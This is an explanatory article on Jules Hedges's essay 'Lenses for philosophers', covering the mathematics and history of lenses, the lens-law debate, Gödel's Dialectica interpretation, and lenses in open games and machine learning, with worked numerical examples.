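# Jules Hedges's essay "Lenses for philosophers"

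## What the essay is and what a lens does

"Lenses for philosophers", which Jules Hedges published on a personal blog on 16 August 2018, is an essay on the history of a mathematical structure called the lens. A lens is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The first turns an input into an output. The second takes a response to that output, such as a correction or a payment, and returns the matching response to the input. Hedges (August 2018) traces the structure through logic, databases, programming, game theory and machine learning, and argues that people in these fields kept discovering it without knowing that others already had.

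Hedges is a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. The Foresight Institute's *Jules Hedges* describes Hedges as a pioneer of applied category theory, which uses the mathematics of composition in other sciences. In a doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London, Hedges (2016) introduced open games, which are pieces of a game that a modeller can join into larger games. This work led Hedges to lenses.

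### A talk to specialists

The essay grew out of a talk Hedges gave in Nice on 10 April 2018 at the seventh international workshop on bidirectional transformations (Bx 2018), held at the ‹Programming› 2018 conference. Researchers in that field look for ways to keep related sources of information consistent; the workshop organisers' examples included databases, software models and program code. Hedges had a half-hour slot for the talk, titled "Bimorphic lenses in compositional game theory". Jeremy Gibbons, an Oxford computer scientist, chaired the session. Hedges had worked on open games for a year and a half before Gibbons remarked at a seminar that the functions inside them looked like lenses.

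Many researchers in the field already thought of a lens as a tool for editing stored data. They also required it to satisfy certain equations, the lens laws, that make the editing behave sensibly. Hedges says in the first paragraph that the essay aims to break such preconceptions. It does so mostly through history, recounting "at least 9 independent rediscoveries" of one idea, the earliest in work that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1958.

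The count of nine discoveries is imprecise. Hedges never numbers them, and added one, from a 1982 thesis, only after a reader of the published essay pointed it out. Another is a claim that the mathematician Robert Rosebrugh made in conversation, which Hedges admits to mentioning to get from eight to nine. The discoverers were also not all unaware of one another, since the researchers who named lenses in 2005 cited two of the earlier works. The argument can still hold with a lower count, because even four or five unconnected discoveries would suggest that the structure is natural.

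The essay has the quick, first-person style of a blog post, with many jokes, some at Hedges's own expense. Hedges reports initially refusing to believe nearly everything in it.

The essay doesn't fit its title very well. Readers need to be comfortable with functions and types, and in places with category theory, since fibrations and comonads come up with little or no explanation. Hedges addresses no argument to philosophers and does not explain why the title mentions them. The closest link to philosophy is Gödel's aim of proving arithmetic consistent. In the early twentieth century, David Hilbert had hoped to put mathematics on a safe footing by proving, with finite and concrete reasoning alone, that its axioms could never lead to a contradiction. As the logician Valeria de Paiva recounts in the Topos Institute's *Dialectica Categories in Computing* (2022), Gödel relaxed the demand for concreteness.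 His consistency proof for arithmetic allowed reasoning about computable functions, including functions that take other functions as inputs, as if they were concrete objects. Whether such a proof gives anyone a better reason to trust arithmetic is a philosophical question, but Hedges gives Gödel's aim one sentence before moving on to the mathematics.

### The forward map and the backward map

A function f: X → Y assigns to every member of a set X exactly one member of a set Y. Programmers usually speak of types instead of sets. The type of an input or output determines what kind of thing it may be, such as a whole number, a sum of money, or a true-or-false value. X × R is the set of all pairs whose first member comes from X and whose second comes from R, so a function from X × R takes two inputs, one from each set.

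In the essay Hedges describes a lens in words. The symbols are in an earlier paper, where Hedges (2017), in *Coherence for Lenses and Open Games*, starts from four sets: X for inputs, Y for outputs, R for responses to outputs and S for responses to inputs. A lens then consists of two functions:

- a forward map, f: X → Y
- a backward map, g: X × R → S

The forward map takes only the input. The backward map takes the same input and a response to the output, and produces a response to the input. Mathematicians write the lens as an arrow from the pair (X, S) to the pair (Y, R), although the responses travel in the opposite direction, from R to S.

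The names of the two halves vary by field. Hedges calls them "view" and "update" in the 2017 paper and "play" and "coplay" in work on games. They are "get" and "put" in *Build Your Own Open Games Engine Bootcamp* (2024), a programming tutorial from the CyberCat Institute, a non-profit that Hedges co-founded.

"View" and "update" suit the example Hedges gives in that paper. The input is a pair of whole numbers, say (7, 4), and the forward map picks out the first, 7. If we replace the 7 with the value "true", the backward map returns (true, 4). It can do so only because it still has the original pair, since the 4 can't be recovered from "true" alone. The replacement has a different type from the number it replaces, which the definition permits because R need not equal Y and S need not equal X.

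Responses can also be things other than edits. Hedges's examples include amounts of profit and, in Gödel's case, attempted refutations of a proof. When the responses are profits, the lens uses x and what f(x) is worth to determine what x is worth.

The essay's verbal description is slightly more general than its formula. Hedges speaks of data "floating over" X and Y, which allows the set of possible responses to vary with the input. Suppose a shop orders x jars and the response is the number that arrive broken. That number lies between 0 and x, so an order of ten jars and an order of fifty have different sets of possible responses. The formula cannot express this because it uses the same set S for every input. In *Generalized Lens Categories via Functors C^op → Cat*, Spivak (2019) gives a broader definition that can, and shows that the ordinary lens is the special case in which every input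 has the same set of responses.

### Joining two lenses

Two ordinary functions compose as long as the output type of the first matches the input type of the second. If f₁ goes from X to Y and f₂ goes from Y to Z, then applying f₁ and then f₂ gives a function from X to Z that sends x to f₂(f₁(x)).

For lenses the types have to match in both directions. The outputs of the first lens must be inputs of the second, and the responses that the second lens sends back must be of the type that the first can receive. Call the two lenses (f₁, g₁) and (f₂, g₂), and let q be a response to the final output. The composite lens works as follows:

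1. Run the first forward map on x, which gives y = f₁(x).
2. Run the second forward map on y, which gives the final output z = f₂(y).
3. Run the second backward map on y and q, which gives r = g₂(y, q).
4. Run the first backward map on x and r, which gives s = g₁(x, r).

The backward maps run in reverse order, and each uses the input that its own step received, which is y for the second and x for the first. The composite backward map therefore sends x and q to g₁(x, g₂(f₁(x), q)).

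Suppose a mill turns 100 kg of wheat into 80 kg of flour, at a cost of £0.20 per kilogram of wheat. A bakery then turns the flour into 120 loaves, at a cost of £0.50 per loaf, and the loaves sell for £240. Quantities move forward through the two steps, and money moves back.

| Step | Input | Output | Value of output | Cost of step | Value of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 80 kg flour | 120 loaves | £240 | £60 | £180 |
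| Milling | 100 kg wheat | 80 kg flour | £180 | £20 | £160 |

Baking 120 loaves costs £60, so the flour was worth £240 − £60 = £180 to the baker. Milling 100 kg of wheat costs £20, so the wheat was worth £180 − £20 = £160.

A miller who knows only that the flour is worth £180 cannot value the wheat, because the cost to subtract depends on how much wheat went in. If yields and unit costs stay the same at every scale, the milling lens has the forward map f₁(x) = 0.8x and the backward map g₁(x, r) = r − 0.2x. The baking lens has f₂(y) = 1.5y, since each kilogram of flour makes a loaf and a half, and g₂(y, q) = q − 0.75y. Together they turn x kilograms of wheat into 1.2x loaves, and takings of q pounds into a value of q − 0.8x pounds for the wheat. With x = 100 and q = 240, the wheat is worth £160, as before. If 150 kg of wheat had gone in and the loaves had still sold for £240 in total, the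 wheat would have been worth £120.

So far the £240 has come from outside the chain. A market can supply it, and a market is also a lens. Suppose that every loaf sells for £2. Loaves enter the market and nothing that matters to the mill or the bakery comes out, so the forward map carries no information. The backward map turns a number of loaves into a sum of money. The CyberCat Institute tutorial gives the general method, which turns any function from X to S into a lens whose output side is empty. Attaching the market closes the right end of the chain and leaves a single function from wheat to money, under which x kilograms of wheat are worth 2 × 1.2x − 0.8x = 1.6x pounds to the chain, or £1.60 a kilogram.

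Lenses also combine side by side. If a dairy next to the mill churns cream into butter, the two businesses together form one lens, which takes the pair (wheat, cream) to the pair (flour, butter) and carries a pair of values back. Neither business uses the other's figures. A pastry shop that needs both flour and butter can then come next, and a modeller can build large networks by joining lenses in sequence and side by side.

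### Why the order of assembly does not matter

Add a third step, a van (f₃, g₃) that delivers the loaves. One could join the mill to the bakery first and then attach the van, or join the bakery to the van first and then put the mill in front. If the two results differed, "the lens for the whole chain" would have no definite meaning. They agree, which Hedges (2020), in *Open games*, a set of lecture slides, calls a non-obvious fact. Writing out the backward map settles it. For a response w to the delivered loaves, both ways of assembling the chain lead to

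g₁(x, g₂(f₁(x), g₃(f₂(f₁(x)), w))).

Each type also has a lens that changes nothing. Its forward map returns the input, and its backward map ignores the input and returns the response unchanged. Lenses therefore form what mathematicians call a category, a collection of things that join end to end in this way, with a do-nothing member for each type.

In the same slides Hedges compares the composition rule with the chain rule of calculus. Let y = x² and z = y². At x = 3 these give y = 9 and z = 81. How far must x move for z to rise by 1.08? The slope of the second function at y = 9 is 18, so y must rise by about 1.08 / 18 = 0.06. The slope of the first at x = 3 is 6, so x must rise by about 0.06 / 6 = 0.01. The desired change goes backwards one step at a time, and each step consults the value that it received on the way forward, just as the baker consulted the weight of the flour. (The division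 fails where a slope is zero.)

All of this assumes that running the first forward map again gives the same result. The composite backward map reruns it to obtain f₁(x), the weight of the flour. With a fixed yield of 80 per cent, the weight is the same each time. But if the yield varies at random from day to day, the second run may give 84 kg when the mill produced 77, and the baker subtracts the cost of more loaves than were baked. The two ways of assembling a three-step chain can also give different results, because one draws the random yield once on the way back and the other draws it twice. The contributors to nLab, an online reference work on category theory, trace the problem to copying: the proof needs "copy, then process each copy" to give the same result as "process, then copy", and random processes break that rule.

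An optic, a generalisation of the lens, solves this problem by storing information instead of recalculating it. Its forward map produces a private record along with the output, and its backward map uses that record in place of the original input. The baker's record would hold the 77 kg that actually arrived. Hedges notes that optics reduce to lenses for ordinary functions, which involve no randomness.

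## Must a lens obey the lens laws?

The definition of a lens does not require its two maps to agree with each other. Suppose a lens displays the city in an address record, and someone changes Leeds to York. A backward map that writes Bath into the record, or erases the street name, still fits the definition, and the lens still composes with others. For this reason many researchers in bidirectional transformations (bx) reserve the word "lens" for pairs that obey the lens laws, while Hedges uses it for every pair. The history in the essay depends on the wider usage, because its examples from logic and game theory do not obey the laws.

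### PutGet, GetPut and PutPut

The laws concern editing. A response to the output is a new version of the output, and a response to the input is a new version of the input, so R = Y and S = X. The backward map then has the form g: X × Y → X. For every record x and all views y and y′, the laws require:

- PutGet: f(g(x, y)) = y
- GetPut: g(x, f(x)) = x
- PutPut: g(g(x, y), y′) = g(x, y′)

Under PutGet, we read back whatever we have just written. Under GetPut, writing back what we have just read changes nothing. Under PutPut, a later edit completely overwrites an earlier one.

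Suppose a record holds a city and a counter of changes. The forward map returns the city. The backward map replaces the city and adds 1 to the counter if the new city differs from the old one. If the record starts as (Leeds, 0), writing York gives (York, 1), from which we read York, so PutGet holds. Writing Leeds instead leaves (Leeds, 0) unchanged, so GetPut holds. But PutPut fails, because changing Leeds to York and then to Bath gives (Bath, 2), while changing Leeds straight to Bath gives (Bath, 1).

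Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, use a version number to make the same point. They call a lens "well behaved" if it satisfies PutGet and GetPut, and "very well behaved" if it also satisfies PutPut, which they treat as optional for a practical reason. In their address book example, the view shows names and phone numbers but hides web addresses. If a user deletes Chris from the view, the backward map deletes Chris's whole entry. If the user then adds Chris again with the same number, it no longer has the web address and fills in a default. Writing the final view in one step would have kept the web address.

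This paper supports the strict usage less than one might expect. Foster and colleagues define a lens as any pair of get and put functions, then add the laws as a further condition. But they insist on the value of PutGet and GetPut, and warn that dropping either "significantly weakens the semantic foundation".

Small changes to the record change which laws hold. The table adapts examples from Wilson (2026), in *Categories of tagged lenses*.

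| What the record holds besides the city | PutGet | GetPut | PutPut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street name that no edit touches | holds | holds | holds |
| A counter of changes | holds | holds | fails |
| A counter of all writes, changed or not | holds | fails | fails |
| A mark that appears after any write | holds | fails | holds |

Wilson explains the pattern by treating the counter or mark as a side effect of an ordinary edit. PutGet still holds because the side effect doesn't affect reading the city. GetPut holds if the side effect does nothing when the city stays the same. PutPut holds if the side effect of a run of edits depends only on the first and last cities.

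Researchers who want laws must also choose which ones. *Towards a Complete Picture of Lens Laws* (2019) catalogues eleven and sorts them into three families. One law, PutTwice, requires only that writing the same view twice has the same effect as writing it once, and the counter of changes satisfies it. Some designers of document editors have weakened PutGet as well. Foster and colleagues describe an editor that keeps two lists of names synchronized. When a user adds a name to one list, the software adds it to the other, so the view the user gets back differs from the one they wrote.

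### What the laws buy

A lawful lens, one that satisfies all three laws, amounts to splitting the data into the part viewed and a part that edits leave unchanged. Foster and colleagues note that if both maps are defined on every input, the laws imply that X has the same structure as Y × B for some set B.

To find the part left alone, pick any fixed view y₀ and write it into the record, which gives b = g(x, y₀). This erases the original view and keeps everything else. Writing the original view back then recovers the whole record:

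g(b, f(x)) = g(g(x, y₀), f(x)) = g(x, f(x)) = x.

The second step uses PutPut and the last uses GetPut. A similar calculation, which also needs PutGet, shows that every view can be paired with every b. For a user, this means changing a view and then changing it back restores the record exactly. This fails for the counter of changes, where changing (Bath, 3) to Leeds and back gives (Bath, 5).

The part left alone can be something other than a visible field, such as a ratio. Suppose a recipe for 4 people uses 500 g of flour, and the view is the number of people. If we change 4 to 6, the backward map changes the flour to 750 g. Every edit changes the flour but keeps the ratio at 125 g per person. This lens, which adapts another of Wilson's examples, still satisfies all three laws.

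Database researchers knew this idea long before anyone spoke of lenses. In 1981 François Bancilhon and Nicolas Spyratos proposed translating an edit to a view into the one change to the database that leaves a chosen "complement" untouched. Foster and colleagues found that very well behaved lenses match these translations, given some technical conditions. They also report a compromise from the database theorist Stephen Hegner, who holds that the strict rule is needed when users should not have to know that a larger database exists, but that a looser one is acceptable when they knowingly edit the database through a view.

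### Hedges's case for the wider name

Hedges calls the laws "undoubtedly important" but thinks they belong to the use of lenses for editing. The general definition is enough to compose lenses in sequence and to prove that how they are grouped does not matter, but it does not imply PutGet, GetPut or PutPut. *Lenses and Learners* (2019), which comes from the lawful tradition, supports this separation. It states that lenses need not be well behaved to compose, and that composition preserves each of PutGet and GetPut. Hedges considered calling the general structures "pre-lenses" or "quasi-lenses" but rejected both names, arguing that something that composes like a lens should be called a lens.

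Often the laws cannot be stated. All three require S = X, because they treat the result of the backward map as a new version of the input. PutGet and GetPut also require R = Y, because they treat a response as a new version of the output. The mill that turned wheat into flour meets neither condition, because its inputs and outputs are in kilograms and its responses are amounts of money. To test PutGet on the earlier figures, we would have to feed £160, the value of the wheat, into a function that takes kilograms of wheat. If we ignored the units, we would get 128 instead of the required 180, the value of the flour, but we could conclude nothing about the mill from that mismatch.

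Hedges calls a lens with four separate types bimorphic, and also likes Cezar Ionescu's suggestion, "outlaw lenses". Haskell programmers use a related kind, the polymorphic lens, which lets an edit change the type of the data, such as by replacing the 7 in (7, 4) with "true". PutGet still makes sense here, because "take the first member" works on any pair, including (true, 4). The types before and after the edit follow a common pattern, whereas the four fixed types of a bimorphic lens need not be related. *Limits of bimorphic lenses* (Hedges, 2018) notes that Edward Kmett had explained informally how polymorphic lenses can obey the laws, but that Hedges knew of no academic work that made this precise.

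In other cases one can state the laws, but they hold only partly. *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020) studies lenses whose backward map revises a belief after an observation, and finds that even exact updating is only weakly lawful. PutPut would be a strange requirement here, since a second observation should add to what we learned from the first.

Separating the types also has a mathematical advantage. Hedges proved that bimorphic lenses between sets have all limits, a family of standard constructions for combining objects, whereas lenses with a single type for data and responses lack some of them. One of these constructions combines two kinds of data into pairs but lets each response concern just one member of the pair. A lens for editing cannot do this, because its response must be a complete new pair. Hedges nevertheless concedes that bimorphic lenses are unlikely to directly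 interest bx researchers.

Neither side disputes any of the theorems, so much of the disagreement is about what the word "lens" should cover. The word still matters because readers tend to apply results about some lenses to everything called a lens. Results about composition apply to both the mill and the address book, but the result about splitting data applies only to lawful lenses. A programmer who expects every lens to undo an edit cleanly will sometimes lose data.

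### Gödel's proofs as lenses

The boldest claim in the essay is that Gödel had found lenses by 1941, when he presented the Dialectica interpretation in a lecture at Yale, 17 years before publishing it. The interpretation replaces each formula A of arithmetic with a formula A_D(w, c) that contains no quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". The variable w stands for a possible proof of A, and c for a possible counter-proof. A is true if some w defeats every c:

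A ⇔ ∃w ∀c A_D(w, c).

To prove "A implies B" in this system, one has to supply two functions. The function f turns a possible proof w of A into a possible proof f(w) of B. The function g takes w and a possible counter-proof c of B, and returns a possible counter-proof g(w, c) of A. Gödel's clause for implication requires that, for every w and c,

A_D(w, g(w, c)) → B_D(f(w), c).

In other words, g(w, c) must succeed against w whenever c succeeds against f(w). The functions f and g have exactly the form of a forward map and a backward map.

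For example, let A be "some temperature n is within 5 degrees of every day's reading", and let B be "some temperature is within 5 degrees of every average over two consecutive days". A implies B because the same n works for both, so f(n) = n. Suppose a critic objects to B that days 3 and 4 had readings of 10 and 20 degrees, which average 15. If n is 21, the average is 6 degrees away. To turn this into an objection to A, the backward map must return a single day whose reading is more than 5 degrees from n. It returns day 3, which is 11 degrees away, because day 4 is only 1 degree away. If n is 9, the average is also 6 degrees away, but the backward map must return day 4. It therefore needs n as well as the objection, just as the miller needed the weight of the wheat.

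Joining a proof of "A implies B" to a proof of "B implies C" composes their lenses in the usual way. The lens laws make no sense here, because the backward map returns a day and the forward map expects a temperature. If the definition included the laws, Gödel's work would not be part of the history of lenses.

However, a lens is a proof only if its two functions also satisfy Gödel's condition, and most pairs of functions do not. For example, if we keep the same backward map but let f(n) = n + 100, the result is still a lens but is no longer a proof.

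Valeria de Paiva expressed the interpretation in category theory from 1989 onwards, and used the resulting Dialectica categories as models of linear logic, a logic that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. The essay recommends this work with the caveat that most of it concerns a variant in which the two maps are independent, so the backward map receives the response but not the original input. In the temperature example, such a map would receive only "days 3 and 4", which is not enough to determine which day to pick.

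In *On a Fibrational Construction for Optics, Lenses, and Dialectica Categories* (2024), Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues show exactly how lenses and Dialectica categories are related. They describe de Paiva's original construction as a category of lenses "augmented with predicates". The predicate records which possible proofs survive which counter-proofs, and a map between two objects must respect it, as Gödel's clause requires. They then build lenses and Dialectica categories by the same method, adding layers that alternate in direction. An ordinary lens has a forward map and one layer above it, the backward map. A Dialectica map has a second layer, which carries the truth of the predicate forward again.

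Barbarossa (2025), in *An excursion into Dialectica and Differentiation*, uses the connection to explain why the Dialectica interpretation resembles reverse differentiation, the method that computes slopes by working backwards through a calculation. The two compose in the same way because both have the structure of a lens, but Barbarossa argues that Dialectica is not itself a form of differentiation.

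### Who else found lenses?

Frank Oles made the next discovery in a 1982 thesis, which defined lenses with all three laws and called the two maps "forgetting" and "replacement". *Type Algebras, Functor Categories, and Block Structure* (Oles 1983) gives the setting, the meaning of programs in languages like ALGOL. Such a program gains variables when it enters a block of code and loses them when it leaves, so Oles needed a way to relate a larger memory to a smaller one inside it.

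Martin Hofmann and Benjamin Pierce arrived at the structure through object-oriented programming, in work that the essay dates to 1995. One type of object often contains everything in another type plus some extra fields. The usual theory supplied a function that extracts the smaller object from the larger. *Positive Subtyping* (1994) added a "put" function that overwrites the smaller part, and equations relating the two functions. Hofmann and Pierce called the link to Oles a coincidence and credited John Reynolds and Bob Tennent with noticing it.

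According to the essay, the word "lens" dates from a 2005 paper by Foster, Greenwald, Moore, Pierce and Schmitt, which launched bx as a field. The same five people had already used it in a technical report, *A Language for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (Greenwald, Moore and colleagues 2003, revised May 2004). Foster and colleagues write that lenses and their laws "are not new". At about the same time, Haskell programmers looking for a convenient way to update parts of large data structures developed what they called functional references. Hedges thinks the credit for these probably belongs to a blog post by Luke Palmer. Somebody soon noticed the connection, and the programmers adopted the name "lenses".

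Hedges advertises nine rediscoveries in an opening paragraph that the essay itself calls "clickbaity". Gödel, Oles, Hofmann and Pierce, the group that named lenses, and the Haskell programmers account for five. The essay also describes Hedges's own work on games, a machine-learning paper by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras, a separate discovery by Spivak, an unpublished one by Robert Rosebrugh, and a construction by category theorists that is closer to optics than to lenses. That makes ten, or nine if the group that named lenses is excluded because its members knew of earlier work.

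The total also depends on whether a lens must obey the laws. If it must, Gödel and the work on games and machine learning no longer count. That leaves three documented discoveries, and perhaps a fourth in Haskell, where programmers treated the laws informally. The total of nine therefore cannot show that Hedges's wider definition is right, because Hedges assumed that definition when counting. The better evidence is that people with no interest in editing data arrived at the same rule for composition.

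The word "lens" is now used for both lawful and lawless lenses. nLab, in a version revised on 12 February 2026, presents them as two different approaches, with lawful lenses describing data that splits into a visible part and a remainder, and lawless lenses organising information that flows in two directions. Each approach has its own generalisations, and nLab lists delta lenses, which track the changes between states as well as the states themselves, among those of lawful lenses. Capucci and colleagues likewise consider the laws important for manipulating data structures and irrelevant in some other settings. In work on editing, too, the word no longer implies the laws. Wilson defines a lens as any pair of get and put functions between the appropriate sets, and adds "very well-behaved" when all three laws hold.

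## Lenses as a model of agents that act and receive feedback

Hedges's own examples of lenses come from game theory. An ordinary model of a game sets out every player, strategy and payoff at once. An open game describes one piece, such as a single decision, and leaves connections for the rest of the game. But the modeller can't judge a decision without its payoffs, which may depend on pieces not yet attached.

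In 2015, Hedges wrote down a way to model agents that act and receive feedback. For a fixed strategy, the play function turns an observation into an action. The coplay function takes the same observation and the payoffs that follow from the action, and returns the payoffs attached to the observation. Hedges found coplay hard to explain, and for a long time spoke of "weird/entangled information flow".

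After finishing the thesis, Hedges moved to Oxford and separated the play and coplay pairs from the rest of the theory. The pairs turned out to be a reversed form of the simple fibration, a known construction from the study of programming languages, so Hedges named them "the op-simple fibration". When Hedges gave a seminar about them, Jeremy Gibbons remarked that they looked like lenses. In the 2017 paper, Hedges thanks Gibbons for noticing the work was "redeveloping the theory of lenses from scratch under a different name". According to the essay, another year and a half passed before Hedges saw the discovery as more than a change of name.

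### A seller with three choices

Suppose a seller can bring 1, 2 or 3 crates of fruit to market, and the price per crate falls as the quantity q rises. The forward map gives this price in pounds, f(q) = 4 − q. The backward map takes the quantity and the price paid, r, and returns the takings, g(q, r) = q × r. To close the lens, we attach what Hedges calls a counit, which sends the price straight back as the response. This leaves a single function from quantities to takings.

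| Quantity | Price per crate | Takings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3 | £3 |
| 2 | £2 | £4 |
| 3 | £1 | £3 |

The lens produces the table, but choosing a row takes a separate rule. For example, the rule "choose a quantity that earns at least as much as any other" selects 2. With the same lens but a different rule, a seller who is content with any takings of £3 or more would accept all three quantities.

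*Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) builds this separation into its definition of an open game, which has a set of strategies, a lens for each strategy, and a best-response rule. The rule takes as input the observation that the player receives and a function from every possible action to its payoff. Strictly speaking, the seller and the market are two open games joined end to end. The seller's game has three strategies and a rule for choosing among them, while the market's has only one strategy.

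Coplay has no role in the seller's own game, because nobody acted earlier. Suppose instead that a grower first plants either an ordinary crop or a premium one. The premium crop sells for 6 − q pounds a crate, so 1, 2 or 3 crates bring in £5, £8 or £9. The seller keeps half the takings and passes the other half back to the grower, minus £2 for storage if the crop is premium.

A strategy for the seller is now a plan that gives a quantity for each crop. Play applies the plan to the crop that arrives. Coplay takes the crop and the revenue and returns the grower's share.

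| Seller's plan | Grower's share, ordinary crop | Grower's share, premium crop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 crates if ordinary, 3 if premium | £2.00 | £2.50 |
| 1 crate of either | £1.50 | £0.50 |

The grower should plant the premium crop under the first plan and the ordinary crop under the second. Planting premium and following the first plan is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither person can gain by changing strategy alone. Bolt and colleagues stress that this condition is compositional, so a modeller can work out the equilibria of the joined game from its pieces.

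The best-response rule tests a plan only against the observation that actually arrives, so it allows some odd equilibria. Suppose the seller plans to sell 2 crates if the crop is ordinary but only 1 if it is premium. The grower then plants the ordinary crop, and the seller never has to carry out the premium half of the plan, which would bring in £5 instead of £9. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium, even though it rests on an empty threat. Open games inherit this weakness from Nash equilibrium.

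### Why games of chance need optics

Some games have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Whatever fixed choices the players make, one of them would do better to switch. Bolt and colleagues wanted open games to cover such cases, and first tried letting both maps of a lens return probabilities. This failed for the same reason that lenses could not handle the mill whose yield varied at random.

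Suppose the seller tosses a coin to decide between selling 1 crate and 3. The takings are £3 either way. But the composite backward map uses a second toss to recover the quantity. If the first toss gives 1 crate, the price is £3. If the second toss then gives 3 crates, the calculated takings are £9, which is more than any quantity can earn. The four equally likely combinations give £3, £9, £1 and £3, an average of £4. This makes the coin toss look as good as always selling 2 crates, although it earns £1 less.

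An optic needs no second toss, because its private record holds the quantity. In symbols, the modeller chooses a set A of possible records and replaces the two maps of the lens with

X → D(A × Y) and A × R → D(S),

where D(Y) means the probability distributions over Y. Bolt and colleagues took this form of optics from Mitchell Riley, and call Riley's suggestion to apply it to open games "crucial and very timely". Riley, then a PhD student at Wesleyan University, had contacted Hedges after reading the paper that connected lenses with open games. The essay admits that Hedges was slow to accept this connection as well.

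A game's context needs a similar change. A used-car dealer may know that a car is faulty when the buyer does not. The buyer's payoff depends on the fault, which is also connected with what the buyer can see, such as a low price. Bolt and colleagues therefore add hidden facts to the context in which they judge a strategy.

### How a learner sends a request

Machine learning gave Hedges the example that finally made coplay intuitive. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, asked how to join two learning algorithms into one. Their answer, which Hedges calls an open learner, has a set P of parameters and three functions. Here A is the set of inputs and B the set of outputs:

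- implement, P × A → B, which computes an output
- update, P × A × B → P, which revises the parameter after seeing the correct output
- request, P × A × B → A, which returns a revised input

With p = 2, the model y = px outputs 6 for the input x = 3. If the correct output, or target, is 5, the squared error ½(y − target)² is 0.5. Gradient descent reduces the error by moving the parameter p against the error's slope with respect to p, which here is x(px − 5) = 3. A step size of 0.1 moves p from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, and the output becomes 5.1.

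The request uses the slope with respect to the input, p(px − 5) = 2, and subtracts all of it from x, giving 3 − 2 = 1. For a fixed p, implement and request are the forward and backward maps of a lens. The essay emphasises that this backward map revises the input and not the parameter. If a program fails to recognise a photograph of a cat, the backward map returns an altered photograph. The program improves only through update, which is not part of the lens.

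A learner working alone doesn't need requests, but a request can give an earlier learner a target. Suppose the input 3 came from an earlier learner, x = wz, with w = 3 and z = 1. The training data contain only z and the final target, 5, so the earlier learner uses the requested value, 1, as its target. From its output of 3, it computes a slope of z(wz − 1) = 2 for w and moves w to 2.8. Gradient descent on the whole chain, y = pwz, gives the same slope, since pz(pwz − 5) = 2. The main theorem of Fong and colleagues guarantees this agreement for a large class of models and error functions. Joining the models and then training them gives the same updates as turning each model into a learner and then joining the learners.

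The request is better understood as a way to pass back a slope. Fong and colleagues also suggest reading it as a corrected input, which would bring the output closer to the target, but here it moves the output further away. The requested input of 1 gives an output of 2, which misses the target of 5 by 3, while the original input missed by only 1. In this model, using the requested input multiplies the miss by 1 − p², so it helps only if p is nonzero and lies between −√2 and √2. An input of 2.5 would give exactly 5, but sending 2.5 back would give the earlier learner a slope of 0.5 instead of 2.

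### Learners inside games

In early 2018 Spivak gave a seminar on this work in Oxford, and Hedges made the same remark Gibbons had once made, that it looked like lenses. The next day Hedges and Spivak showed that open learners fit inside open games. *From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) gives the full proof, which translates each part of a learner as follows.

| Open learner | Open game |
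|---|---|
| parameter | strategy |
| implement | play |
| request | coplay |
| update | best response |

The translation preserves both ways of joining learners, in sequence and side by side. The resulting game works as if a separate player controlled each parameter. In the example, the "best response" to p = 2 is 1.7, and the response to that is 1.67. Each response only moves p closer to 5/3, where the output is exactly 5 and update changes nothing. This fixed point is the equilibrium of the corresponding game. Hedges warns that repeated best responses typically do not converge in other games.

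Not every open game comes from a learner. A learner receives one correct output for each input, whereas a player's best response depends on what every possible action would have earned. If the seller brought 1 crate and found out only that it earned £3, the seller could not tell that bringing 2 would have earned more. Hedges suggests that these counterfactuals are the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory.

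The two can still be close in practice. In a small experiment, Hedges programmed a market with two competing firms and replaced each firm's perfect choice with a single step of gradient descent. Repeated steps quickly reached the market equilibrium, although the program was not formally an example of the theorem.

### Where is the agent?

These results suggest that a lens could be seen as a model of an agent. Fong and colleagues say that research on lenses, learners and open games is fundamentally about how agents exchange and respond to information. Bolt and colleagues describe players as lenses that "care about the feedback they receive".

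But a lens has nothing that corresponds to caring. In the 2017 paper, Hedges reports that lenses without laws are equivalent to open games in which nobody has a strategic choice, which "could also be called zero-player open games". Similarly, *Lenses and Learners* identifies a lens with a learner that has only one possible parameter, which "amounts to barely being a learner at all". A lens alone can describe the market in which the seller acts, but the seller's goal and choice must be added separately.

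Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, make room for them by adding a second pair of connections. A parametrised lens takes a setting from a controller as well as an input from its surroundings, and returns feedback to both. If P is the set of settings and Q the set of possible feedback to the controller, the two maps are

P × X → Y and P × X × R → Q × S.

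For the model y = px, the controller supplies p = 2 and receives the slope 3. Gradient descent is another lens, attached to these extra connections. Its forward map passes p on unchanged, and its backward map turns 2 and 3 into 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

For games, Capucci and colleagues use a selection relation, a rule that says which choices are acceptable given the payoff of every choice. This lets a modeller change the players without changing the game. Suppose two prisoners get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Both prisoners defect if two players each maximise their own points, but both cooperate if one player makes both decisions and maximises the total. Earlier open games merged each decision with the agent who makes it, so they were bad at handling a single agent with several decisions. More recent work,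 such as *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025), also builds on lenses and selection functions.

A lens also describes only one round of action and feedback, but many agents learn over many rounds. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) therefore develops a theory of optics that interact repeatedly with an environment.

### Open games with no agents

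Matteo Capucci, the first author of the 2021 paper, soon found a fault in this treatment of games. The paper describes an agent as a system attached to the controller's connections. Gradient descent fits this description because it is a lens, but a selection relation does not. It is only a label on the set of strategies, and the modeller consults it after assembling the whole game. *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (Capucci 2023), presented at a 2022 conference, concludes that "open games with agency" have no agents. A footnote in the 2021 paper partly acknowledges the problem, saying that the diagrams draw selection functions as if they were in the category of lenses although they are not.

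The repair first replaces the single payoff passed backwards with a function that gives the payoff of every alternative. The play function then determines coplay, which no longer needs a separate definition. Each player becomes a "selection lens". Its forward map passes on the player's current strategy, and its backward map takes that strategy and the payoff function and returns the set of strategies the player would switch to.

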